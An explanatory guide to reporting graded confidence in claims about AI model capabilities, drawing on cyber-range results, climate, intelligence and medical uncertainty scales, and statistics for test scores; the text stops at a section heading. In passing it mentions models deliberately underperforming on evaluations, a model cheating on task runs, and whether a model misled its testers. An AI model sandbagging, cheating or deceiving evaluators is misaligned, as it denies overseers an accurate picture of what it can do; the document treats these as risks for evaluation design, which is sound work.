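# How to report graded confidence in claims about what an AI model can do

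## What does it mean to be confident that a model can or cannot do something?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model does and how well it does it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with over 100 expert contributors, uses the word broadly for any systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or possible impacts, before or after release. Evaluations are necessary because developers don't program a model's abilities directly. They adjust billions of numerical settings until the model does well on its training data, and then have to find out by experiment what else it has learned to do.

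The most familiar kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Other evaluations are more like exercises. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks in which a model starts with some access to the network and must complete a chain of attack steps. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

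Tests like these lead to capability claims, which are statements that a named model can or cannot do a stated kind of task under stated conditions. A positive claim is that the model can do the task, and a claim of absence is that it cannot, or that it does so less often than a stated rate. The evaluator, who runs the tests and reports the result, may be the developer, a government institute or an outside group. Confidence in a claim is how strongly the evidence and the method support it.

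### Capability, performance and propensity

An evaluator observes performance, meaning what the model did on the tasks in a particular test. Most readers want to know about capability, meaning what the model would do if it tried under good conditions. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) describe a case where performance did not reflect capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between updates, but in 2023 Chen and colleagues traced the drop to a superficial change in how the model formatted its code, which the scoring rule could not handle.

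Harding and Sharadin propose a conditional account of capability. A model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across a range of instances of the task whenever it tries. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the settings that control how the model picks its next word, and any software around it. An output counts as a try if the best explanation of it is that it is directed at the task, which doesn't require will or intention. One can check this by varying the prompt. The output should change when something that matters to the task changes, and otherwise stay the same. For example, a model that answers 57 when asked for 23 plus 34 should give a different answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if "plus" becomes "the sum of". If the user had first told it to reply 57 to everything, the answer would still be correct, but it would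 fail the check because it would stay at 57 when 23 became 24.

The check is meant to rule out coincidence. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because he has already seen every one with its label. His record is no evidence that he can detect a forgery. Similarly, Kıcıman and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions, so a high score on that set could not establish causal reasoning.

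The account has trouble with abilities that a model can't be prompted to use. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to try to produce hate speech. Most people would say that the model had lost the ability, yet the conditional may still hold, because the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this problem and suggest counting only what the model can bring about through some action practically available to it. For evaluators, the case is still mostly hypothetical. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes safeguards against biological and chemical misuse that people can consistently get around.

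Propensity is what a model tends to do. On Harding and Sharadin's reading, ordinary safety training mostly changes propensity: the model tries to produce harmful material far less often, but when someone gets it to try, it succeeds about as well as before. Evidence about propensity is poor evidence about capability, and vice versa. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which takes the distinction from work by Shevlane and colleagues in 2023, notes that a system's completing a task is little evidence of when it will attempt it. An evaluator who counts refusals as failures therefore mixes two measurements, and the score will look like low capability when it may only reflect refusals that a different prompt would prevent.

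### What a complete claim contains

The claim "This model can attack computer networks" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies the model version, the kind of task, the conditions, the success rate, and how much effort the evaluator put into elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The same sentence limits the estimate to tasks like those in AISI's test suite, attempted in AISI's own setup with 2.5 million tokens per task. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word, and a token budget limits how much the model can process in an attempt.) AISI explains its approach to elicitation in the surrounding text. It keeps the budget low and the software simple so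 that results stay comparable over time, which understates what models can do. The 16-minute figure is therefore closer to a floor than to the model's limit, which someone who read only the estimate could miss.

A model's abilities can change between versions that share a product name. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's range "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on the kind of computers that run industrial equipment. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a later saved state of the same model, which completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. A claim that "Mythos Preview" could not complete Cooling Tower would have gone out of date without a new product release. The newer checkpoint also completed another range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, although with so few attempts luck alone could explain that difference.

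Stating the conditions for a capability requires deciding what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin treat the trained network as the model and everything around it as background conditions, though if a piece of software stays the same in every test, it makes sense to count it as part of the model. They call this a convention, but it can change what an evaluator reports. If a perfect content filter is placed around a model that can write malware, the model keeps the capability but the filtered product lacks it, so two evaluators could publish opposite findings and both be right. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI tested two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and it warns that the results do not describe performance with safeguards engaged, as in public deployment.

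*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) turns these considerations into a list of what an evaluation should specify. The list includes the model's name and version, whether it is a base model or has had further training, whether the evaluator used it through a raw programming interface or a finished assistant, the tools and budget the model had, the prompting technique, the metric and the statistical analysis. Any of these details can change the conclusion about what the model can do, though most of them sound clerical.

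### Why a failure proves less than a success

On the conditional account, a model has a capability if there is some set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. An evaluator needs to find only one such set to support a positive claim, but has to show that none exists to support an unrestricted claim of absence. Nobody can test every prompt, tool, budget and round of further training that a user might later think of, so failures show only that the methods tried did not reveal the capability.

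How much one success proves depends on how easily luck or outside help could have produced it. A single right answer to a four-option question proves almost nothing, because guessing gets it a quarter of the time. Harding and Sharadin describe a program that emits tokens at random. It has some chance of producing any text, but nobody would credit it with abilities for that reason. By contrast, one completed 32-step network takeover, with no human hints and no memorised solution, shows that the model has the capability, though not how often it would succeed. Harding and Sharadin normally require reliable success before they ascribe a capability, but they allow that for some harmful ones, a single success in any situation may be cause for concern.

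A model can fail a task for many reasons besides inability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable output, ambiguous wording and faults in reading the model's answer, and calls a single failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis". For example, in the April failure on Cooling Tower, the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections of the range, so the test gave little evidence about its skill against industrial systems, as AISI pointed out. The newer checkpoint's success does not show that the April version had the ability, because the model had changed in between.

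Careful evaluators word their findings to reflect the asymmetry. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concludes that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that the capabilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The word "observed" limits the claim to what the evaluation found.

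A claim that a model cannot do something can still be strong when its scope is limited, for example that the model succeeds less often than a stated rate on one kind of task, after a stated amount of effort to make it succeed. If skilled testers had better access to the model than any later user will have and still could not get it to succeed, that is considerable evidence for the claim.

### Success rate, interval and confidence

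Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones was three takeovers in ten attempts, an observed success rate of 30%. The true rate, meaning the rate over endless repetitions, could be quite different. A confidence interval shows how different with a range computed so that, over many repeated samples, it contains the true rate a stated share of the time. For three successes in ten independent attempts, a standard 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

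An evaluator's confidence depends on the specific claim, so neither number measures it. It is close to certain that the model can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended simulated network, however wide the interval. Ten attempts give only weak support for the claim that it does so about 30% of the time. AISI said it could not say for sure whether the model could take over a well-defended network, because its ranges had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

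A perfect score leaves uncertainty too. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, in all 12 runs. The corresponding interval still extends down to about 74%. More runs would narrow it but would not resolve other kinds of doubt. For example, if a model answers 9,000 of 10,000 exam questions correctly, the interval extends little more than half a percentage point either side of 90%. But if the questions and answers were in its training data, a claim about its reasoning would deserve almost no confidence, even though the narrow interval makes the score look reliable.

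When an evaluator states confidence as a number, the standard for judging it is calibration, the match between stated confidence and results. About 80% of the claims an evaluator makes at 80% confidence should prove true. Calibration is judged over many claims, so one mistaken claim at 80% shows very little, while twenty mistakes among fifty such claims would show overconfidence. Claims that a model cannot do something are harder to score. A later success under the stated conditions can refute one, but if the claim has no time limit, no one can ever mark it correct.

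### What the errors cost

Developers use capability claims to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Governments use them to decide where to intervene, and businesses use them to decide which work to give a model. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to settle which decision a test will inform before they design it, because missing a capability and wrongly reporting one cause different harms. If the evaluator misses a dangerous capability, the developer may release a model that helps someone do serious harm. A false alarm needlessly holds back a useful model, and it can also erode trust in evaluations, so that people discount a later warning about a real danger. Overstating a useful skill also harms people, including the businesses that relied on the claim.

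Many of these decisions depend on a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards or other action once a model reaches it. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity covers, among other things, a model that can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI said that, based on preliminary evaluations, it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached that level. This is a weaker statement than saying that Astra had reached it, because it means only that OpenAI lacked good grounds to say that Astra had not. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several companies could not rule out, from their tests, that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards. A rule that requires safeguards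 whenever a capability cannot be ruled out puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model lacks the capability, which is harder to support than the claim that the model has it.

### Sixty failures

Suppose an evaluator tests a new model on a small simulated company network of a dozen machines. The model starts with an ordinary employee's account and succeeds if it gains full administrator control of the network. No human helps it after the opening instruction. The evaluator runs 60 attempts on the same network, each from a fresh start, with the same version of the model, the same tools and the same token budget. All 60 fail. The transcripts contain no refusals, and every run looks like a real attempt. The developer asks whether it can release the model without extra cyber safeguards.

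Suppose a model fails 60 times to take over a computer network. A useful report would state how confident the evaluator is that this version, under these conditions and after this much elicitation, takes over networks of this kind less often than a stated rate. Saying that the model "cannot take over computer networks" would go far beyond the evidence, and reporting only the 60 failures would leave the developer to guess what they mean. The evaluator can calculate the rate, given assumptions about how the attempts relate to one another. Confidence in the claim also depends on things that can't be determined by counting failures, such as whether a better prompt or a larger budget would have changed the result, and whether the model was deliberately underperforming.

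## In what words, and on what scale, should confidence be stated?

The evaluator whose model failed all 60 attempts to take over a network must now tell the developer how much that result supports. AI evaluators have no common scale for this. Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and doctors have scales of their own, and psychologists have tested how readers understand some of the words they use. Some scales rate the probability that a claim is true, and others rate the quality of the evidence behind it. Readers and writers often confuse the two.

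### Scales from three other fields

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, uses both kinds of scale. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) define seven likelihood terms, each with a range of probabilities. "Very likely", for example, means at least 90%. Confidence is a separate judgement about whether a finding is valid, with five levels from "very low" to "very high". Authors base it on how strong the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how much agreement there is (low, medium or high). Evidence is generally most robust when several independent, good-quality lines of it point the same way. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to treat a confidence level as a probability.

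Authors usually give either a likelihood or a confidence level, depending on how much they know. If they know only whether a quantity will rise or fall, they state their confidence in the direction. If they can give a range, they attach a probability to it where possible. If they understand the processes poorly, they assign no confidence level and only describe the evidence and agreement. "About as likely as not" means a probability between 33% and 66%, and authors may not use it to mean that they don't know. The same rule would suit AI evaluation, because a capability that nobody has tested properly is different from one that a model has even odds of having.

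US intelligence agencies also have seven probability bands, set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that analysts usually call ICD 203.

| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
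| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

The same words mean different things on the two scales. An event with a probability of 85% is "very likely" to a US analyst but only "likely" to an IPCC author. At 40%, the analyst would write "unlikely" and the IPCC author "about as likely as not". The IPCC ranges also overlap, so "likely" formally includes 99%. The US bands meet only at their edges, but the US scale has no term for probabilities below 1%. That gap matters for AI capabilities that could cause mass casualties, where a chance of 1 in 100 and a chance of 1 in 10,000 may call for different decisions.

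ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because the combination confuses readers. A 2024 paper from the National Intelligence University, written in 2019, illustrates the problem with two invented countries. An analyst could sensibly hold with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", but not with low confidence that "Sylvania almost certainly will invade", because weak evidence can't justify near certainty. Probability and confidence are therefore different judgements but not independent ones, since poor evidence should pull a probability away from the extremes.

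The paper also describes what happened when the 2007 version of the directive required confidence levels without defining them. All the agencies gave most weight to the quality of their sources, but some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception, so "high confidence" meant different things in different agencies. Most products seemed to default to "moderate". The IPCC has had similar trouble. Janzwood reports in *Confident, likely, or both?* that critics complained that authors applied the IPCC's scales inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remained unclear.

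Medicine has a scale that rates only the evidence. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* describes a system that more than 100 organisations have endorsed for judging research on treatments. It has four levels. "High" means that the raters have a lot of confidence that the true effect is similar to the estimate, and "very low" means that the true effect is probably markedly different. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Raters then move it down for any of five reasons, each of which has a rough counterpart in AI evaluation:

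- Risk of bias covers flaws in how researchers designed or ran a study. An AI evaluator would ask whether the model had seen the questions before, or was deliberately underperforming.
- Imprecision means that the confidence interval is too wide for the decision at hand. Ten attempts at a cyber range often leave this problem.
- Inconsistency means that studies disagree, as when a model does well on one set of hacking tasks and badly on another.
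- Indirectness means that the study differs from the situation of interest. A simulated network with no defenders is indirect evidence about a bank's network.
- Publication bias means that some results never appeared, and selective reporting by developers has the same effect.

Raters judge imprecision by whether the right decision would differ between the two ends of the interval, not by width alone. An interval from 7% to 65% is wide, but it is precise enough if a developer would add safeguards at any success rate above 5%.

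Raters can also upgrade evidence, for instance when the effect is very large or when a larger dose produces a larger effect. Similarly, a model's success rate is less likely to be a fluke if it climbs steadily as the token budget grows.

A study with no comparison group normally provides only "very low" certainty evidence, but *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception that is useful for AI. People who haven't had a colonoscopy rarely suffer intestinal bleeding or perforation in any given month, so a study of more than 97,000 people who had one could provide strong evidence about these complications without a comparison group. Likewise, nobody gains control of a simulated network by accident, so an evaluator doesn't need a comparison group to show that a model did it. But a claim that a model gives novices meaningful help with a biological weapon does need one,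 because some novices might have got just as far with a search engine, and there is no other way to show how many.

GRADE requires judgment, and BMJ Best Practice acknowledges that two people could reasonably rate the same evidence differently. But raters have to record why they raised or lowered a rating, so a reader who disagrees can see where.

### How readers misread probability words

A defined scale helps only if readers take the words as the authors meant them. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested this in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* with 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Each volunteer read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, some of which the researchers had altered so that all the main terms appeared. For each sentence, the volunteer gave a best estimate of the probability the authors meant,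 and the lowest and highest values they might have meant. One group got no guidance, and another could open the IPCC's table of terms at any time. A third group saw the IPCC's numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

When the sentence didn't include numbers, few people understood the terms as the IPCC defines them. For "very likely", only 3.1% of the group without guidance gave a range entirely within the official one. Access to the table raised that to 6.0%. Across the four main terms, the averages were 6.1% without the table and 13.5% with it. This standard is strict, because someone who took "very likely" to mean 85–95% would count as only partly consistent. But for "very unlikely", about half of each group gave a range completely outside the official 0–10%.

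People erred towards the middle of the scale, reading high probabilities as lower than the authors intended and low probabilities as higher. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, found the same pattern in a study covering 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Fordham University's account of the study, the vast majority of participants took "very likely" to mean about 70%.

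The larger study, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu 2016), also tested whether adding numbers to the sentences helps. Nearly 11,000 participants read eight IPCC sentences. Some, chosen at random, saw the words with the translation table available, while others saw the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The numbers brought people's estimates closer to the official meanings and reduced the spread between readers. They also made the terms easier to tell apart and their meanings more alike across languages. For the most extreme terms, the share of correct readings doubled. Even so, for each of the four terms tested, fewer than half of the estimates matched the official range.

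Part of the remaining problem is that the IPCC's scale differs from ordinary usage. Budescu and colleagues asked American participants what the scale's terms meant in ordinary use and calculated new boundaries from the answers. About 40% of British and Australian participants' interpretations matched the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the IPCC's definitions. Budescu recommends boundaries closer to everyday usage, no overlaps, and a numerical range every time a term appears. Authors could narrow the range when the data allow it, for example by writing "likely (65–75%)".

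These participants were members of the public reading about the climate, and specialists who read model reports may do better. If specialists make the same kind of error, though, they would find "The model is very unlikely to help a novice build a weapon" more alarming than the evaluator meant, and "the model can very likely take over a weakly defended network" less alarming. Printing the numbers adds only a few characters to a report.

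### How AI evaluators word their conclusions

AI evaluators tend to report test scores as numbers but state their conclusions in words. SecureBio (2026), which tests models for biological risks, examined two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. On a virology test of 322 questions, the later version scored 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points, and beat every human expert who had taken the test. The margin is too narrow to include uncertainty from the choice of questions, so it presumably reflects only variation between repeated runs.

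SecureBio's wording becomes less exact as its claims become more important. It calls the model's performance on tasks with software tools strong but "less conclusive". The model refused so often on one protein-design benchmark that few runs remained to judge. SecureBio is "uncertain" whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated user, because it didn't test that systematically. It concludes that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remains a critical consideration for biosecurity. That conclusion describes how much attention the issue deserves, and a reader can't convert it into a probability that the model would help an expert do serious harm.

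METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could become dangerous by acting autonomously, estimated the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025. This is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. From this and an extrapolation of past progress, METR concluded that models on the same trend would pose a very low risk of AI takeover over the following six months. Its report uses "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "very low" without defining them, so a reader can't tell whether METR means a risk of 5% or 0.1%.

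The report is more useful on the basis for its conclusion. METR lists the assurances it received from OpenAI, including that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and says it didn't verify them. It also recalculated the time horizon under other assumptions. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting as successes the runs in which the model had cheated raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. Neither changed the conclusion. METR thinks it unlikely that the model misled its testers, but adds that its evidence is weak and that it is less confident than it would like to be. This is close to the IPCC's practice of stating likelihood separately from the strength of the evidence.

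The UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluator Irregular mostly limit the scope of their claims with wording such as "at least capable" and "observed". This keeps the claims accurate but gives a developer no indication of how likely it is that the model can do more.

Google DeepMind instead sets alert thresholds below the capability levels that worry it, so a model can trigger an alert without having reached the level itself. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered the alert for cyberattacks without reaching the level. Readers learn from such an alert that the model may be getting close to the level, but not how likely it is to have reached it.

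### What "cannot rule out" means

When a model may have reached a capability threshold, developers often say they cannot rule it out, as OpenAI did with Astra and its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI could truthfully have said this whether it thought the probability was 3% or 70%.

The phrase "can't rule out" makes more sense as part of a rule for acting under doubt. Suppose a developer would lose an amount *C*, in money and usefulness, by adding safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent expected harm *H* if the model has the dangerous capability. If *p* is the probability that it does, the safeguards are worth adding when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If *H* is 100 times *C*, the developer should act at any probability above 1%. It would then treat the threshold as reached at both 2% and 90%, and might say in both cases that it couldn't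 rule the capability out.

Anthropic applied a precautionary rule of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It added stronger protections against misuse of the model for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but said it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. The decision did not mean that Anthropic had found Claude Opus 4 could help build such weapons, or that it thought the danger was remote.

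For a developer at a threshold, "can't rule out" is a reason to add safeguards, but the phrase can also appear where no such rule applies. METR uses it to note an exception to a forecast. It says it can't rule out a sharp break in the trend of AI progress, perhaps from a new algorithm, but still concludes that the risk is low.

An evaluator can avoid the ambiguity by stating the action and the probability separately, for example: "We are applying the safeguards for this level. We think there is a 10–30% chance that the model has reached it." Stating both would become more valuable if a developer could no longer rule out a capability for any of its new models, because the classification would then be the same every time and only the estimate would show whether the danger was growing. A developer may hesitate to publish an estimate that critics could quote against it, but without one, outsiders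 can't tell how cautious its rule is.

### Rating the ability and the evidence separately

A score can also hide the difference between a weak ability that is well established and a strong one that is barely documented. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for AI agents, which are models that software allows to act on their own. It grades how well developers have built an agent, not the underlying model's abilities. The 40 "capabilities" on its list are mostly engineering practices and safeguards, such as a limit on how long a run can last. But its grading method would also suit claims about a model's abilities.

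Each item gets a rating from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong) and a separate evidence level. Documentation is the weakest usable evidence, followed in increasing strength by code, the developer's own test runs, a published test suite that anyone can rerun, and tests by the assessor or an independent party. A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation gets a 3 with the weakest usable evidence. For a capability claim, the equivalent might be a developer's statement that its model reliably takes over networks, with no transcripts or outside test to support it.

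Naik and colleagues also combine the two judgements into a score. They divide the rating by three and multiply by a credit for the evidence, which is 0.5 for documentation and usually 0.7 for code. A strong safeguard known only from documentation scores 3/3 × 0.5 = 0.50, and an adequate one that the assessor found in the code scores 2/3 × 0.7 = 0.47. The combined score doesn't show that the first agent needs better evidence while the second needs a better safeguard. For this reason, Naik and colleagues also report the ratings and the evidence separately. They describe the credits as conventions, not as probabilities that a rating is correct.

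Naik and colleagues tried the scheme on 30 public agents, using only code and documentation, and gave 18 of them a definite level. The other 12 received a range, because the language models acting as judges hadn't seen the files they needed and the scheme didn't count missing evidence as a failure. AI evaluators could do the same for capabilities they have tested too little to judge. The levels also depended on which evidence the judges saw. When the judges assessed the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same, but when the selection of evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did. Nobody has yet validated the levels against how agents perform in use.

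Separate ratings don't help much if the claim itself is too broad. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and reached different conclusions about two parts of that claim. It found a real jump in the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, and put the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It judged the practical gain in finding flaws unclear.

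A single confidence level for "a leap in hacking ability" would have been too low for exploiting flaws and too high for finding them. The distinction also affects what people should do. A company deciding how quickly to repair known flaws needs to know how well the model can exploit them. If the company is considering paying for the model to search its own code, it needs to know whether the model finds flaws that other tools miss.

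Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, proposes that every scientific result an AI system produces should come with a statement of the nearest stronger claim that the evidence doesn't support. This is meant to keep people from exaggerating the result as they repeat it. A predicted molecular structure, for example, might come with a note that the prediction isn't experimental proof of what the molecule does. In a capability report, the author would write "the model took over our simulated network" and add "we have not shown that it could take over a network with active defenders".

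### Numbers or words?

The main argument for numbers is that people can check an evaluator's calibration over many claims. An evaluator that only calls a capability "unlikely" can always say, if the model turns out to have it, that unlikely things sometimes happen. ODNI similarly tells analysts to be clear enough for others to assess their accuracy, and not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. Numbers also reveal disagreements. Two evaluators who both write "unlikely" may mean 5% and 40%, which could lead to opposite decisions under a precautionary rule.

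The usual objection to stating confidence as a number is false precision. An estimate of 87% looks calculated, even if the evaluator could as easily have written 80%. A former analyst argues in the security publication The Cipher Brief that the US scale makes analysts draw overly fine distinctions, and says that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments they worked on used it. Only the bands at the two extremes of the scale are as narrow as five percentage points, and the others are 10 to 25 points wide, so the complaint that it requires judgements in five-point steps is overstated.

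The objection is stronger when a doubt has no obvious frequency behind it. An evaluator has no record of past cases showing how often an untried prompt would reveal a capability in a new kind of model. People also tend to be overconfident about such things. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts underestimate the uncertainty that comes from misunderstanding a system, and that groups converge on a shared view and then trust it too much. They suggest that group members write down their own estimates before discussion. An evaluation team could easily do the same and publish the spread of estimates.

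These are good reasons to use wide ranges, but not to leave the numbers out. A range such as "between 10% and 30%" shows that the estimate is imprecise, gives a developer much more information than "unlikely", and still lets someone compare estimates across many claims with what happened. If the evaluators can't defend even a wide range, they can follow the IPCC and describe the evidence without giving a probability.

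Capability claims often contain a rate of their own, which makes a sentence like "We are 90% confident that the model succeeds less than 5% of the time" easy to misread. It helps to write the rate as a number of attempts, such as "fewer than 1 in 20 attempts", and to keep percentages for the probability that the claim is true.

### A graded statement for the 60 failures

The claim "The model cannot take over a network" leaves out the model's version, the conditions, the success rate and the probability. The statement below includes them for the example of the 60 failed attempts. It uses the US probability bands, with the numbers printed, and the IPCC's terms for evidence. The limit of 1 in 20 follows from 60 failures if the attempts are independent. The probabilities and details such as the token budget are illustrative. A real evaluator would have to work out the probabilities from all its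 separate doubts.

> We tested version 1.3 of the model on one simulated company network of a dozen machines. The model started with an ordinary employee's account, our standard tools and a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, and got no help after the opening instruction. It failed to gain full administrator control in all 60 attempts. We found no refusals, and every run looks like a real attempt. It is very likely (80–95%) that under these conditions the model would take over this network in fewer than 1 in 20 attempts. It is likely (55–80%) that the same limit would hold on other networks of similar size and defences, for a skilled user who spent a month improving the prompts and tools. Our evidence for the first claim is medium, because we ran many attempts but no outside team has repeated them. Our evidence for the second is limited, because we used only one network and spent two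 weeks on elicitation. We have not shown that the model would fail after further training or with an expert's help, and we make no claim about later versions. We advise the developer to keep its extra cyber safeguards for now, because a success rate just below 1 in 20 would still be useful to an attacker who can try many times. This advice does not mean we think the model has the capability. A success on a 61st attempt would show that the model can take over this network, and would raise our limit from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 13. We would withdraw both claims if we found signs that the model had held back, or if modest changes to the prompt or budget led to repeated success. We would become more confident if an outside team with deeper access to the model spent a month on several such networks and also failed.

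## What can a single test score support?

Suppose a model answers 83 of 100 test questions correctly. With a different 100 questions of the same kind, the score would probably be a little higher or lower. Statisticians call this variation sampling error, and an evaluator can estimate it from the test results.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool. The evaluator wants to know the model's average score over the whole pool, and the score on the test is an estimate of it. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the pool average. When every answer is simply right or wrong, it is

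SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. For 83 out of 100, this gives √(0.83 × 0.17/100), or about 3.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 76% to 90%. A more accurate method, described below, gives 74% to 89%. So the score is good evidence that the model would get more than 70% of such questions right, but not that it would get more than 80%.

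The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. With 830 correct out of 1,000, the interval runs from 81% to 85%.

### Repeated runs

A model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, because the software picks each word partly at random. Miller therefore splits the uncertainty into two parts. If the model answers each question *K* times, the squared standard error is

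SE² = (*V* + *σ*²/*K*)/*n*

Here *V* measures how much the model's success rate differs from question to question, and *σ*² measures how much its results on a single question vary between runs. Repeating the test reduces only the contribution from *σ*².

In Miller's example, success rates on individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so *V* is 1/12 and *σ*² is 1/6. A 100-question test then has a standard error of 5 points with one run, 3.5 points with four, and 2.9 points with an unlimited number. To get below that, the evaluator needs more questions. With the same spread of difficulty, the 322 questions of SecureBio's virology test would leave a standard error of at least 1.6 points, however many times the evaluator repeated them. That is far more than the reported margin of 0.3.

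A common mistake is to count every run as a new question. Ten runs of 100 questions produce 1,000 answers, and putting *n* = 1,000 into the simple formula gives a standard error of 1.6 points in Miller's example, when the correct figure is 3.2 points.

Miller also warns against lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its word choices are, just to make the results steadier. If a model would normally get one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, at zero temperature it always gets the first right and the second wrong. This removes the variation between runs, but it increases the differences in score between questions and can change the average score.

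### Questions that share a source

The simple formula assumes that the questions are independent, but in many tests groups of questions share a source. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong, so the test provides less information than 9,622 independent questions would. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlation between scores within each group. For Anthropic models on DROP, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula. On another reading test, RACE-H, the correction increased the standard error by only about 10%.

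Clustering questions by source multiplies the squared standard error by about 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions per source and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked this formula on GSM-Symbolic, a test that turns school maths problems into templates and changes the names and numbers, and found a correlation of about 0.74. At that correlation, a test with ten variants of each of ten templates has a multiplier of about 7.7, so its 100 problems give about as much precision as 13 independent ones.

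Qiu then drew many tests of 100 problems from the collection. When each problem came from a different template, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score 51% of the time. Tasks from the same source can be less alike than this. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation within projects was only about 0.04. Even so, Qiu calculates that 40 tasks from two projects give only as much information as about 26 tasks chosen at random.

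Clustered methods work badly when there are very few sources, because the test contains little information about how much sources differ. When Qiu estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole projects, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. Estimating the correlation from earlier models' results brought the rate close to 95%.

All 60 failed attempts in the running example took place on one simulated network. They are 60 pieces of evidence about that network but only one cluster of evidence about networks in general, so the graded statement was less confident about other networks.

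### Comparing two models

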